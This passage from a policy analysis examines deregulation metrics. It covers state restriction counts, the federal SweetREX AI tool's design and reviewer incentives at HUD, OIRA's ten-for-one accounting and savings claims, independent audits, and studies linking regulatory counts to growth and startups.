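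Starting from a blank page also makes the results harder to check. A reader can see what has gone when an agency deletes one sentence, but almost every sentence may be different in a rewritten chapter, so a missing exemption is easy to overlook. The drop in words or restrictions will be the combined result of repealed duties, better drafting and mistakes.

### How the programs compare

| Program | What it counts | Target | Role of AI | Check on benefits |
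|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's restriction law | Six listed words and phrases | 30 percent cut, then a statewide cap | None mentioned in agencies' 2024 reports | Agencies explain their choices but need not estimate benefits |
| Ohio's RegExplorer | Words and rules removed | None in the reported prompts | Finds outdated and duplicate text | Staff review and the normal repeal process |
| Idaho's zero-based review | Words and restrictions | No fixed percentage | None in the 2020 order | Agencies weigh benefits against costs |
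| Virginia, until June 2026 | Requirements, and words in guidance | 25 percent, later 35 percent for requirements | Pilot from July 2025 | Agencies write cost-benefit analyses |

Other states are considering similar counts. Texas has set up a Regulatory Efficiency Office, and the advocacy group Texas Policy Research has urged legislators there to adopt "objective performance metrics" for cutting regulation. The group did not specify in its recommendation what the metrics would measure.

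A bill in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) is more specific. As introduced, it would require agencies to report both requirements and restrictions. It defines a restriction as "shall", "prohibited", "required" or other mandatory language that imposes an obligation or constraint on a regulated party. Under that definition, an agency could not lower its count by replacing "must" with a synonym. The count would exclude instructions to the agency itself. It would also exclude a sentence telling small mines that they are "not required" to fill in a form, so an agency could add an exemption without raising its total.

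Such a count takes more work than a word search, though language models have reduced the effort. The definition also wouldn't stop every harmful edit. An agency could still lower its count by deleting the sentence that specifies the coal a mine must report, because that sentence imposes an obligation.

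## Inside the federal deregulation tool: what its documents show

Staff in Ohio prompted their AI tool to find outdated and duplicate text. SweetREX, a tool the federal government tried out in 2025, had a much broader task. Its main job was to find sections of a department's regulations that no statute required.

DOGE staff introduced SweetREX at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool is named after Christopher Sweet, then a third-year economics student, who worked at HUD with Scott Langmack, who had come from a property technology startup. The Washington Post described it in July 2025 as the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". Far more detail came out in April 2026, after Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, obtained internal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The main set, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, contains DOGE's slides and its instructions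 to reviewers. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) quotes the slides' phrase "regulation extermination". The instructions are more useful because they explain what an employee had to do to save a rule.

### The plan for 100,000 deletions

DOGE set out its wider plan in a presentation dated July 1, 2025. It would run the tool on about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to find 100,000 worth cutting, according to extracts from the Post's report in Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. Agencies had until September 1 to draw up their lists, and DOGE hoped to finish by January 20, 2026.

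DOGE reported that, in the trial at HUD, the tool completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* treated these as deletions, but a decision could also be to keep a section, and DOGE's figure doesn't separate the two.

The expected savings came from halving the total cost. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that DOGE put the cost of complying with federal regulation at $3.1 trillion a year and claimed that deleting half of the regulations would save $1.5 trillion. This estimate holds only if the deleted half costs about as much as the half that stays. In the invented state with five rules, one rule accounted for 81 percent of all costs, so the savings depended almost entirely on whether that rule was cut.

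DOGE also predicted $600 billion in investment, $1.1 trillion in extra sales and an $85 billion cut in the federal budget. All its predictions add up to about $3.3 trillion a year, a total that looked logically flawed to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A White House spokesman said at the time that the work was in its early stages and that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit".

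### From a section to a drafted repeal

SweetREX works through a department's regulations one section at a time. It looks up the statutes that the eCFR cites as authority for the section and the part containing it, then copies their text from a congressional website. An AI model then classifies the section as required by statute or not, and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting some of its clauses. WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming* reports that the developers mainly used Google's Gemini models.

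The recommendations go into a spreadsheet with one row per section, where program staff agree or disagree. The software uses the completed spreadsheet to produce a marked-up copy of the regulation and draft two kinds of notice. An ordinary proposal invites public comment. A direct final rule, which an agency uses for changes it expects nobody to oppose, normally takes effect unless someone objects. Lawyers edit the drafts and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs.

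After the comment period, the AI groups the comments by argument. Staff choose which arguments the final rule should address, and the software drafts that rule "within a few minutes". This weakens a safeguard in the usual repeal procedure. Suppose 20,000 people send a form letter about a housing rule, and one landlord explains that the proposal would delete the only clause exempting small buildings. If the AI groups the landlord's comment with the form letters, staff who read only the summaries will miss the mistake the landlord found.

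DOGE claimed that the tool would save more than 90 percent of the time this work takes, but its estimate of how long people need without the tool looks too low. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, DOGE assumed that people need about 36 hours to review over 100,000 comments, or little more than a second each. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry.

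### Nine criteria and one kind of evidence

Executive Order 14219 of February 2025 directed agency heads to identify and repeal potentially unlawful regulations. DOGE based its criteria on that order and on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that courts must interpret statutes themselves and may not defer to an agency's reading just because the wording is ambiguous.

| Criteria | What the AI looks for | What it would need to know |
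|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No clear basis in the statute, a constitutional problem, an unlawful delegation of power, or a major issue that Congress did not clearly hand over | Statutes and court decisions |
| 5 to 7 | Costs that appear to outweigh benefits, harm to innovation or growth, or undue burdens on businesses | Evidence on costs and benefits |
| 8 | Text that repeats a statute and adds nothing useful | The statute |
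| 9 | Different treatment of people by race | The section itself |

A section can therefore be listed because it departs too far from its statute or because it follows the statute too closely. Deleting a section that only repeats its statute is fairly safe, but it doesn't remove anyone's legal duties.

The slide on inputs lists only statutory text to go with each section. It doesn't mention court decisions, the cost-benefit analyses that agencies prepare for their largest rules, or any data on injuries, fraud or compliance costs. Three of the nine criteria concern costs, benefits or burdens, so the model would have had to judge those from the rule's wording and its training. DOGE's instructions describe these judgments as based on "a high-level policy consideration".

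Guesses of this kind would probably lean toward deletion. If a rule makes landlords file a form every year, the model can work out from the text that they have to do paperwork, but not what would happen if they stopped. The rule doesn't mention the tenants who were never cheated because of the form, and the statute usually doesn't either.

A slide on the tool's benefits also says that the drafted notices would include "basic economic impact", with a more complex version due in "a month or so". If DOGE added the economic analysis only at the drafting stage, the tool would already have recommended what to delete. Langmack seems to have kept working on the analysis. The records that HUD later withheld include a document of his whose title describes an approach to economic analysis, and its name suggests it dates from November 2025.

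The tool's way of finding statutes is another likely source of errors. It follows the eCFR's citations, so it would miss any relevant statute they omit. Virginia found that incomplete citations led its tool to flag needed requirements by mistake, and the federal records do not describe how SweetREX avoided this.

### "Statutorily required" as a proxy

The order directed agencies to find unlawful regulations, but the tool mainly tests whether a statute requires a section. Congress often allows an agency to make a rule without requiring it to, and such a rule is lawful. Bull gives the example of a statute that requires a fee but doesn't set the amount. The agency has to choose an amount, but the statute doesn't require any particular one.

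McLaughlin and Scacchi's *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI* describes an AI database that keeps this distinction. It sorts regulations into those a statute directly mandates, those it authorizes but doesn't mandate, those related to the statute but not clearly mandated or authorized, and those unrelated to it. A yes-or-no answer about whether a rule is required puts the last three in the same group, although only some of them raise any doubt about legality. The database also classes 37 percent of more than 56,000 grants of authority as broad and open-ended. A rule issued under such a grant will rarely count as required, even if it does a lot of good.

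DOGE illustrated its slide on inputs with a HUD ethics rule that bars the department's employees from holding certain investments, including a financial interest in housing that the department subsidizes. The rule keeps officials who hand out subsidies from profiting from them. A model could reasonably conclude that ethics statutes allow this ban but don't require it, and deletion would then become the default. Deleting the ban would save private businesses nothing, since it applies only to employees and their families. The slide doesn't show what the tool decided.

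The test also keeps some rules that should go, such as a pointless report that an old statute requires. It still makes sense as a first filter because it shows officials where they have a choice. Virginia's AI pilot made the same comparison and used the results as leads. SweetREX went further and treated "not required" as a reason to delete a rule.

### Keeping a rule takes more work

Under DOGE's instructions, the proposed eliminations "are the default case". Staff who disagree have to note it and explain why, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

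| Tool's finding | Reviewer's decision | Suggested explanation | Further review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Delete | None | None |
| Not required | Keep | 3 to 4 sentences | Look for clauses to delete |
| Required | Keep | None | Look for clauses to delete |
| Required | Delete | 1 sentence | None |

In the strangest case, shown in the bottom row, a reviewer can recommend deleting a section the tool has classified as legally required, give one sentence of explanation and move on. A reviewer who wants to keep a section has to write three or four times as much, then review the section again for smaller cuts.

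This extra work could tilt the results even if the tool wrongly recommended deleting and keeping sections equally often. Suppose it recommends deleting 50 needed sections and keeping 50 useless ones. If reviewers then correct 60 percent of the wrong deletions and 80 percent of the wrong keeps, 20 needed sections are deleted and 10 useless ones stay. Since wrong deletions are usually the more serious mistake, a careful design would require more explanation before a deletion.

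Staff could mention a rule's benefits in those three or four sentences, but DOGE asked that they ideally explain why the section was "essential" to the agency's core mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of its programs. That is a hard standard for a rule that does modest good at almost no cost. An employee might believe such a rule is worth keeping but hesitate to call it essential.

The design also discouraged rewriting. Staff could recommend a substantive revision only "as a last resort", and could enter minor edits in the spreadsheet only if a deletion made them necessary. An official who wanted to exempt small landlords from a form would have had to pursue that separately, even though the exemption might reduce the burden more than deleting ten obsolete sections.

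DOGE defended the tool by saying that agency teams "Make All The Decisions", a line that appears on several slides. A HUD spokesperson likewise told the Post that the aim was to add to the judgment and expertise of staff, not replace them. The instructions partly support this. Reviewers could reject any recommendation or exclude a section from the process, policy and legal leads had to sign off, and lawyers had to edit the drafts. Asking staff for reasons is also sensible, since they might otherwise keep everything out of habit.

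But having the final say doesn't remove the effect of the default. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, object that the process presumed the AI was correct and made staff justify any disagreement in writing. Their concern is strengthened by the fact that the drafting software doesn't refer to the columns where policy and legal leads record their approval, which are for the department's own use. The software could apparently draft a repeal before either had approved it, and the lawyers editing the draft would have to notice that approval was missing.

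### Word counts and the ten-for-one target

The records use word counts to report results. "Quantifies eliminations through wordcount" is tenth on a list of 13 features, and a comparison chart marks DOGE's tool as having all 13 and an unnamed "other AI" as having none. WIRED had earlier described a HUD spreadsheet that showed how many words staff could cut from individual regulations and what percentage "noncompliant" each one was. WIRED could not determine how the percentage was calculated.

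The ten-for-one repeal target applied to officials, and DOGE told agencies in the slides that the tool "ensures each agency can easily meet the 10:1 cut ratio". OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) pairs this ratio with a limit on total costs. DOGE promised that agencies would meet a cost requirement too, when its fuller economic analysis was still about a month away. Officials can tell immediately from a list of deletions whether an agency has ten repeals, but not what those repeals are worth.

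The tool's bias toward deletion is visible in what people asked it to look for and how they set up the review. None of the released records shows that anyone trained or instructed a model to minimize words, so the tool is not a documented case of specification gaming.

### What staff saw

Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that the department had used an AI tool to review hundreds of lines of regulation, possibly more than 1,000. One of them said the tool had made several errors, in some places concluding that a regulation's drafters had misunderstood the law. The employee said the regulation was correct and the AI had "read the language wrong."

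This is good evidence that the errors were real and that a person caught at least some of them. It isn't enough to estimate an error rate, because the employee mentioned only "a couple places" and nobody has published a check of the other recommendations. The tool's default makes this kind of error more serious, because a needed section that the model misreads starts out on the delete list.

How many such errors got past reviewers depends partly on how much time they had. Neither HUD nor DOGE has said how many people took part, but ten people working on nothing else for two full weeks could have spent about 44 minutes on each of the 1,083 sections. That is enough time to read a short section and its statute, but not to find out who relies on it.

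Lawyers were also scarce. HUD's Office of General Counsel had lost 39 percent of its staff by June 2025, including many managing attorneys, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). Under DOGE's instructions, attorneys would join discussions of staff changes "at times", when available. An expert quoted by Government Executive (2025) warned against relying on an AI answer just because it seems confident. Doing so is more tempting when the person who would normally check the answer has left.

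### What the withheld records might settle

Nobody has publicly traced a HUD rule or repeal to SweetREX. A person familiar with the records told FedScoop that the records and the Federal Register don't show whether the tool's recommendations led to one. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses doesn't list the tool, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed SweetREX. WIRED reported in July 2026 that no US law requires the government to disclose that it used AI to write a rule, so a repeal could have started with SweetREX without the published notice mentioning it.

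Most of the instructions to the model are also missing. One slide cites more than 8,000 words of "prompt engineering", but HUD released only the nine criteria from it. The next slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", and HUD withheld everything below the title. That slide might show what the unexplained percentage means, or how confident the model had to be to recommend keeping a section.

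Those details could matter a great deal. ProPublica obtained the prompt for another DOGE tool, which looked for Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica concluded that two lines had influenced the results most, because the AI cited them most often, and experts said that both were poorly defined. The prompt also told the model to flag diversity programs but didn't define them. SweetREX's criteria include "undue burdens", and it is unclear whether the longer prompt says what makes a burden undue. A source told FedScoop that a model prompted to deregulate would tend to find reasons to deregulate. The research on sycophancy makes that plausible, but testing it on SweetREX would require the prompts.

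HUD withheld more than 100 documents, some under a claimed privilege for "deliberative AI input", an extension of the rule that protects frank discussion among officials. Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, found no apparent precedent for this, and John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that a computer has no need for candor. Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School was more sympathetic, since an official may try several prompts while thinking a problem through. But the case for secrecy is much weaker for a finished prompt that someone has run on 1,083 sections than for an early draft.

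Democracy Forward is still seeking more government records through a lawsuit, *Democracy Forward v. OPM* (2026). HUD, the White House budget office and two other agencies denied its claims in January. The most useful documents would be the completed spreadsheets, which should show how often staff overruled the tool and in which direction.

### After the trial

DOGE's target date for finishing passed in January 2026. Revell reported that by July, the administration's regulatory plan covered 702 rules. That figure isn't directly comparable with 100,000, because one rule can repeal many sections, but nothing in the plan suggests that the government was about to delete half of its regulations.

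The work has continued elsewhere. WIRED found that Langmack's LinkedIn profile lists him as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents to do so. According to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, released records confirm that the Department of Veterans Affairs has used AI to repeal guidance. Outsiders may find that use harder to follow, since agencies can often withdraw guidance without asking for public comment.

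Other agencies mainly want AI for different parts of the process. The Transportation Department planned to use Gemini to draft new rules, going from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, according to Undark (2026). By August 2026, several agencies were using or testing AI to manage public comments on rulemaking, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

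All of these uses depend on people to check the results. Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026) reports that in October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts. The official was talking about AI at the department in general, but DOGE defended SweetREX mainly by saying that staff would review every recommendation.

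DOGE will not publish the results itself. Its website went offline in June 2026, and the budget office has said there will be no closing report on DOGE's savings or workforce cuts, according to WTOP News' *DOGE won’t get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026).

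## Federal totals against independent audits

But the White House does publish a yearly account of its wider deregulation program. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) compiles it under the accounting rules of Executive Order 14192, which set the ten-for-one target in January 2025.

### What counts on each side

The order, published as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* in the Federal Register (2025), requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. The combined cost of new rules and repeals also had to be "significantly less than zero" in fiscal year 2025. The order defines "regulation" to include memoranda and guidance documents, but exempts rules on national security, foreign affairs and immigration.

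OMB's guidance, much like the 2017 two-for-one order, counts deregulatory actions more broadly than regulatory ones. Any final action that lowers costs counts as deregulatory, including a minor change to guidance. An agency can also earn credit toward its ten deregulatory actions, but no savings, by formally withdrawing a significant proposal left over from the previous administration. A new rule counts as a regulatory action only if it adds costs and is "significant", which roughly means it has large economic effects or raises new legal or policy questions.

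If an agency issues one significant rule and twenty minor ones, and repeals twenty minor ones, it has one more rule than before. Its official ratio is still 20 to 1, because minor rules count only when they are repealed. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* defends this on the grounds that significant rules impose most of the quantifiable costs, and that counting small repeals encourages agencies to remove small burdens. Those are decent reasons for rewarding agencies this way, but the ratio still doesn't measure whether regulation grew or shrank.

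OMB foresaw some gaming, so OIRA can withhold credit from an agency that splits one repeal into several to raise its count. But agencies can save surplus credits indefinitely, so a year of easy repeals can offset new rules much later, as long as those rules fit within the agency's cost limit.

### 646 actions

OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones between January and September 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump slashed rulemaking in 2025. The hard part starts in 2026* counts 155 significant rules in calendar year 2025. OIRA's count of five regulatory actions excludes significant rules that cut costs, are exempt or fall outside the reporting period.

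| Agency | Deregulatory actions | Savings ($ billions, present value) |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 118 | 128.6 |
| Homeland Security | 32 | 47.7 |
| Health and Human Services | 40 | 19.3 |
| Veterans Affairs | 86 | 5.6 |
| Agriculture and Transportation | 151 | 0.2 |
| All others | 219 | 10.4 |
| Total | 646 | 211.8 |

The number of actions is a poor guide to how much money was saved. Agriculture and Transportation took 23 percent of the actions but produced less than 0.1 percent of the savings. Fourteen agencies reported zero savings from a combined 108 actions, although an action has to reduce costs to qualify. Presumably the savings were too small to register in millions of dollars, or nobody estimated them.

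The itemized list in OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report* helps explain the high count. One tax notice appears eight times, once for each old document it declared obsolete. Agriculture's 73 actions include 38 entries for Forest Service manuals and handbooks, mostly about grazing, and six of those concern a single forest. Updates to pipeline safety standards account for another 18 entries. The order calls for ten existing regulations, and each old document can fairly count as one, so this need not be deliberate padding. But the total then depends on how many documents an agency's old guidance happened to be split into.

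Some of the actions plainly helped people, such as letting airline passengers keep their shoes on at security. Others are more doubtful, such as the Justice Department's withdrawal of a guide called "Five Steps to Make New Lodging Facilities Comply with the ADA", for which it got credit. The Americans with Disabilities Act still applies to hotels, so they have the same duties as before but no longer have the guide to explain them.

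OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* justifies counting such documents by calling them regulatory "dark matter" that imposes requirements on the public. This is supported by the experience of British Columbia, where guidance once contained more than half of the province's obligations. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), a critique from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, also accepts the point. But it objects that every new administration reverses its predecessor's guidance, which is much easier than repealing a rule. It also objects that most of the 218 changes to the code removed text about defunct programs. The Department of Agriculture, for example, cut tobacco rules for programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier.

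### Where the $211.8 billion comes from

The savings are a present value, the sum today that is worth as much as a stream of future savings. OIRA normally assumes that a repeal lasts forever and discounts future savings at 7 percent a year. Repealing a rule that costs $200 million a year therefore counts as about $2.9 billion in savings, while delaying it for one year counts as $200 million.

The $211.8 billion total is equivalent to about $14.8 billion a year, or roughly $44 per American. It assumes the rules are never restored. If a later administration restored them after ten years, the savings would be worth only about $104 billion. A lower discount rate would raise the total, so not all of OIRA's choices make the savings look larger.

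The GW Regulatory Studies Center aims its main criticism at the Treasury, which accounts for 61 percent of the savings. It argues that none of the Treasury's 118 actions was a rulemaking and that most just declared old tax documents obsolete. Some of those documents explained provisions that Congress had repealed years before. Nobody was spending money to comply with these documents, so withdrawing them saved nothing.

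That is right about the tax documents but probably wrong about the money. OIRA's list also includes a Treasury rule that exempts American companies from reporting their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them) to the government. The American Action Forum's *2025* (2026), a review of the year by a center-right think tank, lists it as a final rule that saves $84.0 billion. The Treasury's total of $128,571 million is exactly what $9 billion a year comes to under OIRA's method. The sum of 118 separate estimates is unlikely to match such a round annual figure, so almost all of the total probably comes from one estimate, most likely for this rule. If so, the obsolete tax documents raised the number of actions but added little or nothing to the savings.

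The ownership rule's reports are meant to help investigators find out who is behind a shell company, but the $211.8 billion doesn't subtract anything for the public's loss of that help. OMB tells agencies to count only effects they have traditionally treated as costs. If a safety rule prevented medical bills and agencies had always called that a benefit, they don't subtract the bills that follow its repeal from the reported savings.

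An older order still requires agencies to weigh benefits before they repeal a rule, but that safeguard has weakened. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), OIRA used an October 2025 memo to encourage agencies to defend repeals with legal arguments rather than economic analysis, and to cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 28, or 14 for rules an agency considers unlawful on their face.

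The Center's case is stronger for Homeland Security. Two of the department's 32 actions formally ended a security program for chemical plants and its online compliance tool. Congress had let the program's authority expire in July 2023, so companies already had no duty to comply, and OMB's guidance limits savings to costs that would have come after the repeal. But the department's $47.7 billion in savings may also include the value of the time airline passengers save by keeping their shoes on at security. OIRA has not published the worksheets behind each figure, so outsiders can't tell how much each action contributed.

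The Center also criticizes Health and Human Services for claiming a routine annual Medicare rule as deregulation. The American Action Forum lists that rule among the five most expensive of the year, at $0.8 billion, so it may instead be one of the department's two regulatory actions.

### The case for the official figures

The Forum's tally for calendar 2025 shows net savings of $129.7 billion, a record in its data. This is support from outside the government, but it depends on two rules. One is the ownership exemption, and the other is the repeal of minimum staffing standards for nursing homes, which is worth $55.1 billion and doesn't appear on OIRA's list for the fiscal year. Without those two, the year's rules would have added $9.4 billion in costs. Federal savings seem to be about as concentrated in a few rules as costs were in the invented state with five rules.

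The administration has better evidence that it has limited new rules than that it has cut old ones. American Action Forum's *The Deregulation Scorecard* (2026) says the strategy's biggest effect is probably strict control of new costs. Rules that increased costs added about $14 billion in 2025, low by the standards of the past two decades. The GW Regulatory Studies Center also considers the slowdown substantive. It counts 43 economically significant rules in the administration's first year, compared with 70 in Biden's and 54 in Obama's, though the first year of Trump's first term had only 23.

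The White House's *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Efforts* (2025) makes a similar argument about an early freeze on pending proposals that it says could have cost over $180 billion. It adds that complicated rules protect established companies from new competitors. Neither effect would show up in a count of repeals. However, the exemptions leave some new costs out of the official account. By the Forum's figures, among rules that mention the order, those that claimed an exemption or left their status unclear cost $3.1 billion, as much as those counted as regulatory.

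### The plan for 2026

Revell reports that the July 2026 plan lists 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 in the previous one. Its projected savings of $1.5 trillion are seven times the 2025 figure. In October the Environmental Protection Agency alone claimed more than $1.6 trillion in savings, according to WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026). The law professor Dan Farber calls the agency's claim "a house of cards, based more on spin than economics" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026).

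A few rules again seem to account for most of the estimated savings. In January, the two largest proposals on the American Action Forum's list together had estimated savings of just over $1 trillion. One would withdraw the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle standards based on it, and the other would relax fuel economy standards. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* expect the plan to harm health and the environment, harms that the official savings would not reflect.

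OIRA had not published its accounting for fiscal 2026 by early December, but the 2025 accounting didn't come out until late December either. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the 2026 results will be a better test, because each agency is due to get its own cost limit in advance, and deleting obsolete text will do little to meet it.

### What happened to the code

McLaughlin (2026), in *Can Trump’s Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, examined the text of the federal code instead of the official list. Restrictions had fallen by 9,751, or 0.87 percent, and words by 611,419, or 0.57 percent, net of new text. The makers of the federal AI tool had hoped for a much larger cut, half of all regulations. The fall in restrictions is also about the same size as one in 2022 that occurred because two environmental actions moved text into incorporated documents.

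McLaughlin also audited 2,334 final rules with Dariel Rozinsky, classifying each by what its text did. They found 481 deregulatory rules (21 percent), including 162 repeals and 128 delays. A delay and a permanent repeal each count as one action, although OIRA's own method can value the repeal 14 times as highly. In a separate breakdown, 55 of the 481 traded off safety or the environment, 99 changed market standards and 327 were "pure efficiency". The last label needs some caution because a rule's text can show that a form was eliminated, but not always who relied on it.

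Only 13 of the 481 rules had dollar figures, which total $696.5 million a year in savings and a one-time $320.2 million. McLaughlin describes the results as initial and the dollar total as a strict lower bound. That total evidently leaves out the ownership exemption, which would be worth about thirteen times the annual savings if the Treasury's figure comes from that rule.

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
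|---|---|---|
| Official count | Rules, guidance and forms, January to September 2025 | 646 actions, 218 of them changing the code |
| Text of the code | Additions and deletions together | Restrictions down 0.87%, words down 0.57% |
| Audit of rules | 2,334 final rules, some from January 2026 | 481 deregulatory |
| Official savings | Present value, without lost benefits | $211.8 billion |
| Savings in the audit | The 13 rules with dollar figures | $696.5 million a year |

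The only valid subtraction among these figures is 646 minus 218, because the smaller group is part of the larger one. The other differences can't be read as exaggeration. The 481 rules in the audit, for example, don't show that OIRA missed 263 changes to the code, since the audit covers a different period and defines deregulation differently. The two savings figures are even less comparable. One is a lump sum for the whole government, and the other is a yearly amount for 13 rules, equivalent to a lump sum of about $10 billion.

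Savings of $211.8 billion could be accurate even if restrictions fell by only 0.87 percent. The year's most valuable action was an exemption, and an exemption can make the code longer.

### Classify first, then measure

McLaughlin, who helped create RegData, now recommends "a dashboard of independent gauges" and warns that without good measurement, each side can pick one number and call it the whole story.

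Analysts first read each final rule and classify it as deregulatory, regulatory, mixed, a delay, a trade-off with safety or the environment, or neutral. They then measure the change in the code's text and, separately, the change in costs and paperwork. For costs, McLaughlin would report the official figure alongside an audited one that excludes obsolete, expired and nonbinding rules. A third figure would test other discount rates and time horizons. Other measures cover guidance and enforcement, because an agency can ease a rule just by inspecting less often. Analysts also need to value delays and trade-offs separately before anyone claims a net benefit.

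The table applies this to four rules. McLaughlin classified the first three, and the fourth is a delay, according to its title. The dollar figures come from the American Action Forum.

| Rule | Class | Effect on costs | What to value separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean agency deletes a cross-reference | Deregulatory, but housekeeping | Close to none | Nothing much |
| American companies exempt from ownership reports | Mixed, since foreign companies must still file | Saves $84.0 billion | Help in tracing shell companies |
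| New water standards for the Delaware River | Regulatory | Adds $2.3 billion | Healthier fish and other aquatic life |
| Later deadlines for oil and gas emission rules | Delay | Saves $1.4 billion | Extra pollution in the meantime |

A simple count of deregulatory actions would give the first and second rules equal weight. The dashboard distinguishes between them and shows which questions about each rule remain unanswered.

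### Could an AI system do the classifying?

McLaughlin's slide on auditing cost savings includes the line "AI will eventually deliver". AI is probably already good enough to do a first pass of the classifying. Processing 2,334 documents would cost about $4 at the per-document price paid in DOCKET to extract duties from 40,000 rule documents.

Researchers would still have to test the model. They could have two lawyers independently classify a few hundred rules, then compare the model's classifications with both. They should also report errors for each class, because only 55 of the 2,334 rules were deregulatory trade-offs with safety or the environment. A model that never flagged one would be right 98 percent of the time but useless for finding lost protections.

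AI would help less with the later steps, which depend on facts outside the rule. The text of a repeal doesn't show whether chemical plants were still spending money on a lapsed program, or how often investigators used ownership reports. A model can find such evidence only if someone has collected it.

The classes could also become a new target. If the White House ranked agencies by how many of their rules a model labeled deregulatory, officials would learn to write rules that get that label. They could emphasize relief in the preamble, the explanation published with a rule, and mention a new duty only briefly. They could also split one repeal into five to raise their count. OMB's guidance forbids this, but it leaves enforcement to OIRA, which also announces the total.

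Some of this is preventable. The model could classify only the changes to the legal text, without the preamble, and count each changed duty as one item so that agencies gain nothing by splitting a rule. An office that gets no credit for deregulation, such as Congress's Government Accountability Office, could run the model, publish the criteria and every label, and have people recheck a random sample after the rules are final. Agencies would know the standard but not which rules the reviewers would check.

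Using several measures also makes gaming harder, because deleting text that has no effect would raise the count without changing the audited costs, and dropping a useful protection would show up as a lost benefit. This requires someone to estimate the costs and benefits, but only 3 percent of the deregulatory rules in McLaughlin's audit had a dollar figure of any kind. Until more of them do, the count will be the only complete measure on the dashboard, and politicians will probably keep quoting it.

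## Do counts track costs, growth or harm? Statistical studies and an inquiry

Most rules have no cost estimate, but the restrictions in their text can be counted. Economists have therefore studied whether industries with more restrictions grow more slowly or attract fewer new businesses. If they do, a count would be some guide to burden even without a cost estimate. Several studies have used RegData to test this, and their results conflict.

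### Growth and new businesses

The most alarming estimate comes from Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020), in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*. They used data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012 to fit a model in which regulation affects how much companies invest in innovation. They concluded that the increase in restrictions since 1980 had reduced annual economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points. In their model, the economy would have been nearly a quarter, or $4 trillion, larger by 2012 if restrictions had stayed at their 1980 level.

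The $4 trillion estimate depends heavily on the model being right, because nobody has observed an American economy with restrictions frozen for three decades. The study also measures output, which captures a rule's costs much better than its benefits. A rule that keeps a retired miner alive for another ten years adds very little to output. *Fiscal & Regulatory Analysis*, a policy analysis from the America First Policy Institute, still uses the estimate. It projects a declining version of this drag to 2035 and assumes the government loses 19 cents in revenue for each dollar of lost output.

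Bailey and Thomas (2017), in *Regulating Away Competition*, studied new businesses between 1998 and 2011. A 10 percent increase in an industry's restrictions was associated with 0.5 percent fewer new firms and 0.9 percent less hiring, and the association was stronger for small firms. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2022), in *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size*, found that the same increase was associated with 0.5 percent fewer firms of every size, but lower employment only in small firms.

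Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, reached a different answer. The share of American business establishments that were new fell from 13.7 percent in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession, and they wanted to know whether federal regulation was the reason. They used 75 industries from 1999 to 2013 and estimated this equation:

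Y = β₀ + β₁ ln(Reg) + λ + γ + ε

Y is the startup rate, the percentage of the industry's establishments that are new. Reg is the industry's restriction count. The term λ removes anything that affected all industries in the same year, such as a recession, γ removes lasting differences between industries, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The equation therefore tests whether an industry's startup rate fell when its own restrictions grew faster than usual.

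They found no significant link between regulation and startups. The estimate of β₁ was slightly positive, which would mean that more regulation went with more startups. The result changed little when they allowed for delays of up to two years, separated general rules from industry-specific ones, and included the regulation of an industry's suppliers and customers.

The study was reasonably precise, so its finding of "no significant link" is unlikely to mean that it simply missed a large effect. Restrictions rose by about 3 percent a year in the average industry, so even the most negative effect within the usual margin of error would have lowered the startup rate by only about 0.6 percentage points over the whole period. The result is also more credible because Tabarrok works at George Mason University, where the Mercatus Center built RegData, and people there had little reason to hope that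 the count would explain nothing.

### Why the studies disagree

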